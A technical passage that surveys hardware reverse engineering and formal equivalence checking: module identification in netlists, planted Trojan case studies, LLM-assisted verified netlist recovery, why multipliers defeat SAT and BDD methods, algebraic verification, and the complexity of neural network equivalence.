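The tool doesn't know r, e or s, and each of them may be a complicated function of other wires. It avoids having to find them by fixing L and q in the function it reads from the netlist. What remains of a function after some of its inputs are fixed in this way is called a cofactor. For a real counter, the three cofactors are

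- with L = 1 and q = 0: f = ¬r·e + s
- with L = 1 and q = 1: g = ¬r·¬e + s
- with L = 0 and q = 1: h = ¬r + s

In a counter, f, g and h are the same for every bit, so the tool uses a SAT solver to compare each of them across all the bits. If any of them differs between bits, the candidate is not a counter.

Subramanyan and colleagues describe this test as a way to rule candidates out. Passing it does not quite prove that a candidate is a counter, because the three cofactors omit the case L = 0 and q = 0. For example, suppose the lower of two flip-flops flips at every tick and the upper one takes the value 1 unless both are 1. Starting from 00, they alternate between 11 and 00. Both bits have f = 1 and g = 0, and h applies only to the upper bit, so the pair passes even though it does not count. Comparing the fourth cofactor, k, as well and checking that h = f + g and k = fg would close the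 gap. The functions r = ¬h, e = f and s = k then make the counter formula true.

The tool found five counters in the oc8051.

### How much of a chip the modules cover

The different searches often find modules that share gates. The read logic of a register file, for example, contains many multiplexers, which the tool also reports separately. On larger designs the tool produces tens of thousands of modules, so a final optimisation step chooses a set that covers as many gates as possible without overlaps.

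Subramanyan and colleagues tested the tool on eight netlists, including a network router, the controller of a voting machine and several processors. The modules it found covered 45% to 93% of each netlist's gates. Coverage was above 70% on the three largest designs and highest on a 16-bit processor, which is mostly regular arithmetic and storage. The smaller designs had proportionally more irregular control logic, which is hard to identify automatically. The slowest run took just over three minutes.

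They also tried the tool on a real system-on-chip, a single chip that combines several processing units, with 375,090 combinational elements and 34,318 latches. Removing buffers, delays and paired inverters that do not affect the logic left 168,730 combinational elements. The searches for counters and shift registers still timed out, so the researchers used the chip's separate reset signals to divide it into the seven units named in its datasheet. The tool then took slightly over two hours to find modules covering 68% of the remaining gates. One structure of more than 12,000 gates, which reads the display memory, needed an algorithm written specifically for this design.

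The 68% is a share of gates, and about 54,000 gates were not assigned to any module. Azriel and colleagues warn that counting gates can be deceptive, because regular arithmetic is easy to find and often makes up most of a circuit, while the few gates of the control logic probably hold more of the information.

Later results from Klix and colleagues show how much the figure depends on the design. After their work on the iPhone chip, they generalised their method and tested it on six designs for two families of FPGA. An SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to numbers and arithmetic, compared each candidate block with a library of operations under different settings of the block's control inputs. It confirmed an operation for 94% of the carry chains under at least one setting. Yet the share of combinational gates they could assign to arithmetic ranged from 1% to 91% and averaged 32%. It was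 high for signal-processing designs and low for processors.

### Two planted Trojans

To see whether partial coverage could still help to find malicious logic, Subramanyan and colleagues planted a Trojan in each of two test designs.

In the voting machine, a secret sequence of seven key presses selects a candidate, who then receives every later vote until someone enters the sequence again. The tool reported several more decoders and demultiplexers, two more multiplexers and one more register than in the clean design. One of the extra multiplexers chose between the button the voter had pressed and a stored value. The researchers argue that an analyst would have noticed this multiplexer, because the design has few of its kind, and could then have traced its select signal to the logic that recognises the key sequence.

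The Trojan in the oc8051 is a kill switch. After five XOR instructions in a row, it zeroes every result that the ALU sends to the accumulator, the processor's main working register. The tool found the extra counter that counts these instructions and a group of gates that can force the ALU's output to 0. Decoders attached to the counter control those gates. Even an analyst who didn't know what the counter counted would have reason to be suspicious.

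In both cases, the tool identified ordinary parts without labeling anything as malicious, and a person had to see that the parts made no sense together. The researchers also knew where the Trojans were and could compare each infected design with a clean one. They did not test whether an analyst without that knowledge would have found the Trojans, so the cases are plausible illustrations rather than evidence of a detection rate.

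A correct proof about one module can miss a Trojan outside it. The kill switch zeroes the ALU's result after the ALU has computed it, so every proof about the ALU still holds in the infected chip. Widening the module's boundary to include the zeroing gates would not help, because the Trojan's trigger would become another side input. The formula requires only that some setting of the side inputs works, so the solver could choose one that keeps the Trojan off.

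### From modules to whole designs

A wrong boundary or a missing library entry usually leads to the opposite mistake, a missed match. If a block contains a few extra gates or computes a function that isn't in the library, the tool leaves it unnamed, which doesn't show that anything is wrong with the block. Karadağ and colleagues list 15 papers, published between 1998 and 2025, that confirm guessed functions with SAT solvers, BDDs, quantified formulas, algebra or similar methods. But they point out that some methods for identifying modules assume perfect boundaries, or assume that the engineer already knows which wire corresponds to which input of the library module.

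Even when they succeed, the register and memory checks of Subramanyan and colleagues do not determine the order of the bits within a word. Klix and colleagues inferred the order by starting from adders and memories, where it is known, and carrying it along the wires to neighbouring registers and multiplexers. On their test designs, this method ordered 86% of the groups of wires on average, and 97% of the orders they could check were correct. It is a good heuristic, but it does not prove the order.

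Two systems from November 2026 avoid several of these problems by proving the whole recovered design equivalent to the netlist. Both use large language models to make the guesses and formal tools to reject the wrong ones.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, recovered short, readable descriptions of 30 combinational netlists from a 2022 contest and proved that each description matches its netlist on every output bit for every input. For one netlist, the model's candidate had most of the arithmetic right but kept failing the check. Tests the model selected around the largest values of one internal sum showed that the netlist treated 511 as 511 but 512 as −512. The proof succeeded after the candidate was corrected to treat the sum as a signed 10-bit number.

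Fifteen of the 30 proofs came from a direct comparison of the two circuits. The other fifteen needed algebra or a combination of smaller proofs. For the largest netlist, which has 91,584 gates and computes a sum of 13 products, the system built an intermediate circuit and proved it equal to both the netlist and the readable description. WolFEx, an earlier program for the same task, had reported success on 26 of the netlists. According to Tang and colleagues, however, its published version is unsound because it returns "true" if it finds no counterexample before time runs out. RTLREX returns "unknown" in such cases.

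These 30 circuits have no memory, but *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) handles designs that do. Its system, LOCA, groups related flip-flops and gives each language-model agent all the logic that computes the next values of one group. The agent rewrites this logic as readable code. A checker either proves the rewrite correct or returns a counterexample, and after repeated failures the system keeps the original gates. Other agents then combine the pieces. The final proof shows that, after one reset cycle, the recovered code and the netlist give the same outputs in every later cycle, for any sequence of inputs.

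LOCA succeeded in 88 of 119 runs. When Efe and colleagues gave the same models the whole netlist in a single prompt, 7 of 152 replies succeeded. The largest design the final version recovered has 4,909 gates, far fewer than the system-on-chip. But the proof covers the complete design, with no gates left out, so any Trojan in the netlist must also be in the recovered code, though someone still has to read the code and notice it.

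Equivalence alone doesn't make the code worth reading. Efe and colleagues point out that a line-by-line copy of the gates would pass the proof, so they count a run as successful only if the result also removes more than 60% of the netlist's Boolean operators. Tang and colleagues had the same problem in a second experiment, on 100 complete truth tables. Their system described all 100 exactly, but 20 of the descriptions were just Boolean formulas over single bits, with no recognisable operation.

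A proof about the whole netlist also can't establish that the netlist matches the chip. The two may differ because wires were misread, for example, or because the manufacturer camouflaged gates so that their appearance doesn't reveal their function. Efe and colleagues simulated camouflage by giving false labels to the gate types in a 43-gate design. Even for an attacker who knew how the defender had processed the design, random simulation left 379 possible readings of the labels. LOCA can prove its code equivalent to the netlist under whichever reading is used, and it sometimes produced compact code from wrong readings.

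To test their netlist against the real chip, Klix and colleagues placed a small adapter board between the chip and the iPhone's circuit board and recorded the signals going in and out. They fed the recorded inputs to a simulation of the recovered netlist and compared its outputs with the chip's. They regarded the solver's proofs about arithmetic blocks as a starting point, and the recordings as necessary to validate the result as a whole. Unlike a proof, this comparison covers only the inputs that the phone sent during the recording.

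## Why are the proofs usually feasible, and when do they fail?

Equivalence of logic circuits is coNP-complete, so there are presumably pairs that no checker can handle in reasonable time. Yet chip companies have used equivalence checking widely for over 20 years, as Biere and colleagues note, and Siemens, Cadence and Synopsys all sell tools for it. Checking is usually feasible because coNP-completeness is about the hardest pairs, and the circuits engineers compare are usually related. Either a program derived one from the other, or both follow the same textbook method. Multipliers are the best-known example of circuits that are still hard to check.

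### Shared wires, narrow cuts and exact merging

A synthesis program changes a design through many small rewrites, and many internal wires keep their old function. SAT sweeping merges these wires, starting at the inputs, so one question about the whole circuit becomes many questions about a few gates each. *SAT-Sweeping Enhanced for Logic Synthesis* (Amarú, Marranghello and colleagues, 2020) reports that usually only a few percent of the gates within a single design can merge, but the share is much larger when a miter joins two versions of the same design.

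*FORWORD* (2025) describes a program that sweeps whole multi-bit numbers instead of single wires. In comparisons of AES encryption circuits, it merged about half of the nodes, after which equivalence was trivial to prove. When it compared a multiply-and-divide unit with a reference multiplier, it merged relatively few nodes, but they were the ones the proof needed, so the location of the merged nodes matters more than their number.

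Biere and colleagues show that shared wires are much of the reason these proofs are feasible, not just the speed of modern solvers. They took a miter of two identical circuits, which structural hashing proves instantly, and translated it into 97,516 clauses. The solver Kissat needed 107 seconds with both of its methods for finding equal variables switched off, 16 seconds with clause-level sweeping, and 0.02 seconds when it could also imitate structural hashing.

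*On Structure-Aware SAT Solving* (Goldberg, 2026) explains why an ordinary solver does so badly at equivalence checking. Two similar circuits have a short proof of equivalence, which relates their internal points step by step from inputs to outputs. But a clause-learning solver essentially searches the truth table in large chunks and doesn't follow the structure that would lead it to the short proof.

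It also helps if a few wires separate the part being compared from everything before it. The checker can then try all values of those wires and ignore the rest. Liu and Young (2025), in *Simulation-based Parallel Sweeping*, built a checker that runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and does this for up to eight wires at a time. That takes at most 256 combinations of values, however many inputs feed the wires. A mismatch is inconclusive because it may be a false alarm. Suitable sets of wires also don't always exist. On a square-root circuit, the GPU engine removed only 0.7% of the miter.

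Merging also introduces no errors, however many merges are made, because replacing a wire with one that is equal on every input changes no output. If the merges were only approximate, and each of 1,000 merged pairs disagreed on 0.1% of inputs, the errors could in the worst case affect every input.

Whole proofs also combine without loss, so Tang and colleagues could verify their largest netlist through an intermediate circuit. This circuit shares most of its gates with the netlist, so an ordinary checker could prove the two equivalent, and only the other half of the proof needed algebra.

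Finally, the specification is a circuit, or easy to turn into one. "Adds two 64-bit numbers" fixes the output for every input, and many circuits satisfy it, so the engineer can choose the one most like the netlist. This choice matters more for recovered modules than for ordinary chip design, because a reference from a library is not an earlier version of the netlist and may share few wires with it. For multipliers, *ReVEAL* (2025) infers the architecture of each of the three stages, then compares the netlist with a verified multiplier of the same architecture.

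### Two 64-bit adders

A 64-bit adder has 2^128 possible input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the bits in column i, and suppose two adders compute their carries by the two formulas used earlier:

cᵢ₊₁ = aᵢbᵢ + bᵢcᵢ + cᵢaᵢ and dᵢ₊₁ = aᵢbᵢ + dᵢ(aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ).

Both adders start with a carry of 0. As in the 32-bit example, once cᵢ and dᵢ are merged, the next pair of carries depends on only three bits, so an eight-row truth table proves them equal. By induction, 64 of these proofs, with 512 rows in total, cover all the carries. The sum bits are aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ ⊕ cᵢ in one adder and aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ ⊕ dᵢ in the other. Once the carries are merged, these are the same gates with the same inputs, so structural hashing completes the proof.

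Each extra column adds one more proof of eight rows, whereas it multiplies the number of input pairs by four.

Now replace one of the adders with a carry-lookahead adder, which is faster because it doesn't wait for each carry in turn. With qᵢ = aᵢbᵢ and pᵢ = aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ, it computes the carry out of the first four columns directly:

d₄ = q₃ ⊕ q₂p₃ ⊕ q₁p₂p₃ ⊕ q₀p₁p₂p₃ ⊕ d₀p₀p₁p₂p₃.

This wire still equals c₄ in the ordinary adder, but it no longer depends on d₃. The checker has to compare c₄ and d₄ over nine variables (the eight data bits and the incoming carry), which gives 512 rows. For a 64-bit adder made of 16 such blocks in a chain, the carries between blocks take 8,192 rows in total. Designs with several levels of lookahead need somewhat larger checks.

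If no wire in one adder equals any carry in the other, the induction has no internal matches to use. The checker then has to compare the top sum bit over all 128 inputs at once. This is still feasible for addition because the BDDs are small in a good variable order. *SAT, Computer Algebra, Multipliers* (Kaufmann, Biere and Kauers, 2019) reports that SAT solvers also verify the equivalence of adders easily. With shared carries the proof takes very little compute, but adders can be verified without them. For multipliers without internal matches, neither method is a feasible fallback.

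### Why multiplication defeats decision diagrams

*On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions* (Bryant, 1991) proves that a BDD for the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes, whatever the variable order. This bound grows exponentially, but for 64-bit numbers it is only 256 nodes, which is too small to show a practical obstacle. Woelfel raised the bound to 2^(n/2)/61 in 2005, according to *Upper and lower bounds on the OBDD-width of a special integer multiplication* (Qin, 2026). The newer bound is about 70 million nodes for 64-bit numbers and 3 × 10^17 for 128-bit numbers.

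To see where the growth comes from, let y be a number with just two 1 bits, 1 + 2^h. Then

xy = x + 2^h·x,

which is x plus a copy of itself shifted by h places. Each column adds the bits xᵢ and xᵢ₋ₕ, and the middle bit of the product depends on the carries from the columns below it. For an ordinary adder, the diagram stays small because it tests the two bits of a column one after the other. Here the bits that belong together depend on h, and h is part of the input. An order that puts neighbouring bits of x together will separate bits that are 20 places apart.

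A counting argument shows that every order has this problem. When the diagram has read half of the n bits of x, n²/4 pairs consist of one read bit and one unread bit. There are fewer than n possible distances between two bits, so more than n/4 of these pairs must be the same distance h apart. For that h, the diagram has to store many of the bits it has read until it reaches their partners, and each stored bit can double the number of nodes, as it did for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + … in the bad order. Pairs that share a bit complicate the count, and the exponent in Bryant's theorem is n/8 rather than n/4.

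Fixing y in this way cannot make a diagram bigger, so the full multiplication function needs at least as many nodes.

### Why SAT solvers struggle too

A lower bound for BDDs says nothing about SAT solvers, which don't have to build a diagram. But they also do badly on multipliers.

A typical multiplier computes every partial product xᵢyⱼ and then adds them. An array multiplier adds them row by row, while a Wallace tree combines rows in groups of three, with many additions in parallel. Both get the same total, but most of their intermediate sums contain different partial products. The two circuits may therefore have few equal wires between the partial products and the outputs.

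According to *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*, modern SAT solvers could not prove in 12 hours that the middle outputs of two 16-bit multipliers are equal. Simulating all 2^32 input pairs took four minutes.

Multipliers can be easier to compare when one is derived from the other. Liu and Young checked 1,024 copies of a 64-bit multiplier against versions optimised by a synthesis program. The sweeping tool ABC took about 40 minutes in total, or 2.3 seconds per copy, even though the numbers were four times as wide as in the 16-bit case.

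When a clause-learning solver reports "unsatisfiable", its learned clauses amount to a resolution proof. If every resolution proof for a problem is long, better heuristics cannot make such a solver fast. *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (Beame and Liew, 2017) gives a general method for constructing polynomial-length resolution proofs of xy = yx and similar identities. This disproved Biere's 2016 conjecture that even xy = yx needs resolution proofs of exponential length.

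Proofs of polynomial length can still be impractical. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (Liew, 2026) gives O(n^6 log n) as the length of the best known proofs of xy = yx. For n = 64, n^6 alone is about 69 billion. In experiments, solvers did not find these proofs even with substantial guidance.

For associativity, Liew proved that there are no short proofs to find. Any resolution proof that (xy)z = x(yz) for n-bit numbers has size at least

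2^Ω((n/log n)^(1/4)),

where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. The argument sets x and z to numbers with few 1 bits and leaves some bits of y free. What remains contains a matching puzzle: pair off the members of two groups, when one group has one member more than the other. Anyone who counts the members sees at once that this is impossible, but earlier work had shown that for suitable graphs, resolution needs exponentially many steps to prove it.

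The theorem is a limited explanation of what engineers see. It gives no useful number for 64-bit multipliers, doesn't cover the common Booth multipliers, and concerns associativity rather than two designs for the same product, so it doesn't explain the 12-hour failure on 16-bit multipliers. Still, it makes it less likely that tuning a solver will fix the general problem, and two decades of tuning have not helped much here. On multiplier benchmarks submitted to the 2025 SAT Competition, Kissat did no better than the 20-year-old solver MiniSat.

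### Proving multiplication with algebra

Algebraic methods don't need a second circuit with matching wires. They treat each bit as the number 0 or 1, so an AND gate computes the product xy, an inverter computes 1 − x, and an XOR gate computes x + y − 2xy. From here on, + means ordinary addition.

A half adder adds two bits x and y. Its carry is k = xy and its sum bit is s = x + y − 2xy, so

2k + s = x + y.

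The products have cancelled. This is enough to verify a 2-bit multiplier with inputs 2a₁ + a₀ and 2b₁ + b₀ and output bits s₀ to s₃. The circuit computes s₀ = a₀b₀. One half adder adds a₁b₀ and a₀b₁, which gives s₁ and a carry k. Another adds a₁b₁ and k, which gives s₂ and s₃. The claim to prove is

8s₃ + 4s₂ + 2s₁ + s₀ − (2a₁ + a₀)(2b₁ + b₀) = 0.

The program works backwards from the outputs:

1. The last half adder gives 2s₃ + s₂ = a₁b₁ + k, so it replaces 8s₃ + 4s₂ with 4a₁b₁ + 4k.
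2. The other half adder gives 2k + s₁ = a₁b₀ + a₀b₁, so it replaces 4k + 2s₁ with 2a₁b₀ + 2a₀b₁.
3. It replaces s₀ with a₀b₀ and multiplies out the brackets. Everything cancels.

That proves the circuit correct for all 16 inputs. The same method works for larger multipliers, whose full adders satisfy 2c + s = x + y + z. The circuit can add its partial products row by row or in a tree without changing the final result, because every adder preserves the total.

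*Avoiding Big Integers* (Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen, 2026) describes the general rule. If the program substitutes the gate equations in order from outputs to inputs, and replaces x² with x for every input bit x, the remainder is 0 exactly when the circuit meets the specification, so the method is sound and complete. A nonzero remainder contains only input bits, so the program can read a counterexample from it.

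The polynomial can grow to millions of terms during the calculation, because the terms may cancel only late. Carry-lookahead adders, which many multipliers use for their final addition, are a common cause. To avoid this growth, Kaufmann and colleagues' program replaces the complicated final adder with a simple one, uses a SAT solver to prove that the two are equivalent, and verifies the simplified multiplier with algebra. It handled multipliers with 2,048-bit inputs. *Improving AMULET2 for verifying multiplier circuits using SAT solving and computer algebra* (Kaufmann and Biere, 2023) presents a fully automatic tool that combines the two methods.

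AMulet2 relies on recognising parts of the multiplier by their gate patterns, which logic synthesis can alter. TalisMan2.0, by Hofstadler and colleagues, recognises small adders by their truth tables instead. For larger parts, it generates sample values, fits linear equations to them, and uses a SAT solver to prove or refute each equation. Substituting linear equations doesn't make the polynomial explode in size. If the tool can't find a suitable equation after enlarging the part three times, it goes back to substituting gate by gate.

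The coefficients in these calculations also get large, up to 2^127 for a 64-bit multiplier. TalisMan2.0 avoids this by calculating modulo several small primes. If it uses enough of them, the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that the result also holds for ordinary integers.

Hofstadler and colleagues tested TalisMan2.0 on 192 multipliers of 64 bits with different architectures and on 15 multipliers of 32 to 128 bits that ABC had optimised. It was the only tool in the comparison to verify all 207 within the limit of 300 seconds each. AMulet2 verified all 192 unoptimised multipliers but failed on some of the optimised ones. TalisMan2.0 solved 98 using only linear equations and 79 using only gate-by-gate substitution, so it needs both techniques to verify the full set. The paper gives a breakdown of running times for a selection of 15 multipliers, which took from 2.3 to 88 seconds.

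All 207 multipliers were correct, so the test doesn't measure how quickly the tool finds a counterexample. That speed would matter to a reverse engineer, because many of their guesses will be wrong.

Methods specialized for one kind of structure can be even faster. Manjrekar (2025), in *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books*, reports that a tool at Arm handles the adder trees of 64-bit multipliers in less than a second. The tool doesn't yet automate the proof about how the circuit forms its partial products.

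### What current checkers can and can't do

Many arithmetic circuits mix additions and multiplications, and general checkers have become better at handling them by combining methods. The hybrid checker in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking* sweeps as usual, but uses either a SAT solver or exhaustive simulation for each pair of wires. It uses simulation if the logic contains many long chains of XOR gates, which are hard for SAT solvers.

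In one industrial miter, simulation proved ten pairs of wires in 3 to 132 seconds each, while the SAT solver could not prove them in an hour. Simulation ran out of time on another 16 pairs, which took the SAT solver less than a hundredth of a second each.

On 50 industrial miters with a one-hour limit, the hybrid checker solved 45, compared with 25 for ABC, 26 for a SAT solver alone, and 23 for a BDD program. The five unsolved miters have about 14,000 to 25,000 gates, which is small by the standards of modern chips. With 64 threads, the parallel version ran about 77 times as fast.

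Liu and Young's miters are far bigger, with 6 to 62 million nodes, but the size is a little misleading. They made most of them by copying a smaller design 1,024 times. The largest one, which computes logarithms, has only 32 inputs per copy, so exhaustive simulation is possible. Their GPU engine solved four of the nine miters alone and passed what remained of the others to ABC. Some of the running times were:

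| Circuit | ABC | Commercial checker, 16 threads | GPU engine with ABC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithm | unfinished after 122 days | 33 hours | 33 hours |
| Multiplier | 40 minutes | 54 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Square root | 5.7 hours | 8.5 hours | 5.7 hours |
| Voter | 17 hours | 19 minutes | 10 hours |

The combination was 4.9 times as fast as ABC on average, but no checker was best on every circuit. Liu and Young suspect that the commercial tool, whose workings are secret, contains a method that suits the voter circuit.

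Automatically specialised solvers may also help. The best circuit-equivalence solver in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* uses SAT sweeping. It solved three of four validation problems and the baseline solved one, but four problems are too few to conclude much.

*A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) calls equivalence checking of combinational circuits "settled" as an engineering task, thanks to SAT sweeping and computer algebra. This seems about right for a design and its optimised version, or for a multiplier of a familiar type, but too strong for industrial arithmetic in general, given those five unsolved miters. A check that times out doesn't show whether a reverse engineer's guess is right, but the engineer can still try a reference with a different architecture, cut the block into smaller pieces, or switch to algebra.

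## What would equivalence mean for a neural network, and how hard is it to decide?

Two logic circuits are equivalent if they produce the same output bits on every input. Neural networks output numbers, so two networks can also be nearly equal, or give quite different numbers that lead to the same decision. Anyone who claims two networks are equivalent has to say which of these they mean.

### The same numbers, nearly the same, or the same decision

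Let f and g be two networks with the same inputs and outputs, and let D be the domain, the set of inputs that the claim covers. Strict equivalence is the definition used for hardware:

for all x in D, f(x) = g(x).

ε-equivalence lets each output be off by a tolerance ε:

for all x in D and every output i, |fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)| ≤ ε.

Top-1 equivalence is for classifiers, which give every class a score and choose the class with the highest one:

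for all x in D, argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ gᵢ(x),

where argmax is the position of the largest score. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, give the example of two classifiers that output (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15) for the same input. Both choose the second class, although their scores for it differ by 0.1.

Two ε-equivalent networks can choose different classes even when ε is small. For example, the scores (0.501, 0.499) and (0.499, 0.501) differ by 0.002 but select different classes. ε-equivalence guarantees the same choice only where the winning score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε.

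Top-1 equivalence is also stricter than it looks, and two separately trained classifiers will almost never satisfy it on a large domain. A boundary where the two scores tie separates the inputs that f labels "cat" from those it labels "dog". If g has its boundary in a slightly different place, f and g give different labels to the inputs between the two boundaries. One option is to check equivalence only on a small domain, such as a box around a single photo in which each pixel may change a little. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a version of equivalence that takes the classifier's confidence into account and can therefore hold on much larger parts of the input space.

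### One weight of 0.999

The equation

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

holds for every real number x. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) uses it to carry a number unchanged through any number of layers. Now suppose that training produced a weight of 0.999 instead of 1:

0.999·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

If x is 0 or less, this is still exactly x. If x is positive, it is 0.999x, so the error is 0.001x. The network is strictly equivalent to x on [−1, 0]. On [−1, 1] it is not, but the error is at most 0.001. On the whole real line no ε is large enough, because the error grows without limit as x increases. At x = 1,000,000, for example, it is 1,000. A claim of equivalence that doesn't state its domain could mean any of these.

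Training rarely produces a weight of exactly 1, so strict equivalence is more likely when somebody has deliberately rewritten a network. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z).

Eleftheriadis and colleagues also point out that approximate equivalence need not be transitive. With ε = 0.01, the function x is equivalent to x + 0.01, which is equivalent to x + 0.02, but the first and last differ by 0.02. A chain of k comparisons guarantees only that the first and last functions differ by at most kε. Error does not accumulate this way in SAT sweeping, because its merges are exact.

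### Building gates out of ReLUs

To see how hard these questions are, it helps to notice that a ReLU network can imitate a logic circuit. On bits,

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y).

In the AND formula, x + y − 1 is positive only when both bits are 1. With these gates, a network of about the same size can copy any logic circuit, so if the domain contained only bits, comparing networks would be at least as hard as comparing logic circuits.

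But the domain is usually a continuous box such as [0, 1]ⁿ. At x = y = 0.75, the AND gate outputs 0.5, which means nothing in logic. A proof of hardness has to stop such inputs from counting as solutions, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, do this with two ReLUs per input:

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) = |x − ½|.

On [0, 1] this reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1.

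They then translate 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of three terms, and the question is whether any values of the variables make it true. For a formula with n variables, the network computes

N(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − tⱼ₁ − tⱼ₂ − tⱼ₃),

where tⱼ₁, tⱼ₂ and tⱼ₃ are the terms of clause j, with 1 − xᵢ in place of a negated variable. The first sum is n/2 if every input is a bit and smaller otherwise. On bits, the second sum counts the false clauses. So N(x) = n/2 exactly when x makes the formula true.

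The formula (a OR b OR c) AND (NOT a OR b OR NOT c) has three variables, so n/2 is 1.5. The values a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 make both clauses true, and N outputs 1.5. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the second clause is false and N outputs 0.5. Setting all three inputs to ½ avoids any penalty for false clauses, but the first sum is then 0, so N outputs 0.

One more ReLU turns this into a question about equivalence. Let

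M(x) = ReLU(N(x) − n/2 + 1).

M outputs 1 at any values that make the formula true, and if there are none, M is 0 on the whole box. In that second case, rounding every input to the nearest bit leaves some clause false, which subtracts a penalty of 1 from N. If each clause has three different variables, moving the inputs back reduces that penalty by at most the total distance moved, and the first sum falls by at least as much. N therefore never exceeds n/2 − 1. So checking that M is strictly equivalent to a network that always outputs 0 means proving that the formula has no solution. Since M reaches 1 when there is a solution, allowing any tolerance ε below 1 leaves the problem just as hard.

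Restricting the network usually doesn't make the problem easier. Sälzer and Lange show that deciding whether a network can reach a given output is NP-hard even when every weight and constant is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) shows that three hidden neurons are enough to make it NP-hard to decide whether a network with bits as inputs ever outputs anything but 0. The proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each input bit assigns one number to a group, two neurons apply a penalty if the sums differ, and the third adds an amount so small that it matters only if the sums are equal.

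According to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025), strict equivalence can be decided in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer, but the problem is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one. With one hidden layer, each neuron puts a straight crease in the output where it switches on. A program can check that the difference between two networks is 0 everywhere by checking that the creases in each place cancel, then testing a few points. For example, the two neurons in ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) crease the output at 0 by equal and opposite amounts, so the creases cancel. They would not cancel if one of the weights were 0.999 instead of 1. This method fails with a second hidden layer because that layer can bend the creases themselves.

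### A certificate made of switches

These constructions show that the problem is at least as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. For the problem to be coNP-complete, every difference between two networks must also have a short certificate. For logic circuits, a counterexample is such a certificate, but a network's inputs are real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues gave an early proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. To show that the problem is in NP, they guessed an input and ran the network on it, but they didn't limit how long the input's numbers could be. Sälzer and Lange found this gap and fixed it by guessing which neurons are on instead of guessing the input.

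Once each neuron is fixed as on or off, each ReLU outputs either its input or 0, so the network is a linear function. The conditions for each neuron to be on or off are linear inequalities. Together with the domain and the condition that the error exceeds ε, they form a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. Suppose the claim is that 0.999·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is ε-equivalent to x on [−1, 1] with ε = 0.0005. If we guess that the first neuron is on and the second is off, then x is between 0 and 1 and the error is 0.001x. This exceeds 0.0005 for any x above 0.5, so any such x in the domain disproves the claim.

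The repair also rescues the original argument. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose numbers are not too long, so a counterexample of reasonable length exists whenever there is one at all. (The hardness half of the early proof had a mistake too. Its device for penalising non-binary inputs accepted everything from 0 to 1, and Sälzer and Lange replaced it with the one above.)

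Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, applies the same idea to strict equivalence, with a certificate that lists the state of every neuron in both networks and an output that differs. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete under any of the usual distance measures. In the 2024 paper, Teuber and colleagues proved that Top-1 equivalence, whose status had been unclear, is also coNP-complete.

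Strict equivalence of logic circuits is also coNP-complete, so worst-case complexity does not separate ReLU networks from logic circuits. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) translates networks with whole-number weights, and with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, into formulas of a logic in which statements can be partly true. Apart from some degenerate cases, two such networks compute the same function exactly when the rules of that logic can turn one formula into the other. One version of AND in this logic is max(0, x + y − 1), the same gate as before.

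Hardware proofs usually succeed despite their worst-case difficulty, so if neural networks are harder to verify in practice, the cause must be some property of the networks that people train and compare.

Real-valued inputs can make verification hard even when a network has few of them. A logic circuit with four inputs has a truth table of only 16 rows, but Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for networks with four inputs and at most four neurons in each layer. Their networks can store a long string of bits in the digits of a single number. If the network's output becomes its next input, and the number of rounds is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether the output will ever reach a given region. The same question is decidable for sequential logic circuits because they have finitely many states. The results for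 networks assume numbers of unlimited precision, which no real chip has.

### What exponentials change

Everything so far depends on ReLUs being piecewise linear. Many networks also use smooth functions, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), tanh, or softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by dividing each e^(xᵢ) by the sum of these terms. These functions are curved, so guessing which neurons are on no longer reduces the problem to a linear program.

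Suppose a checker has to decide whether two outputs built from exponentials are exactly equal. Computing enough digits will eventually reveal any difference. But if the outputs are equal, the digits will match forever, so the checker will never stop unless it can prove equality another way.

Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide the truth of any statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, and logical connectives and quantifiers. He also asked whether an algorithm can still do this when statements may use the exponential function, which has been an open problem since the 1950s. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that verifying a certain class of neural networks is decidable if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

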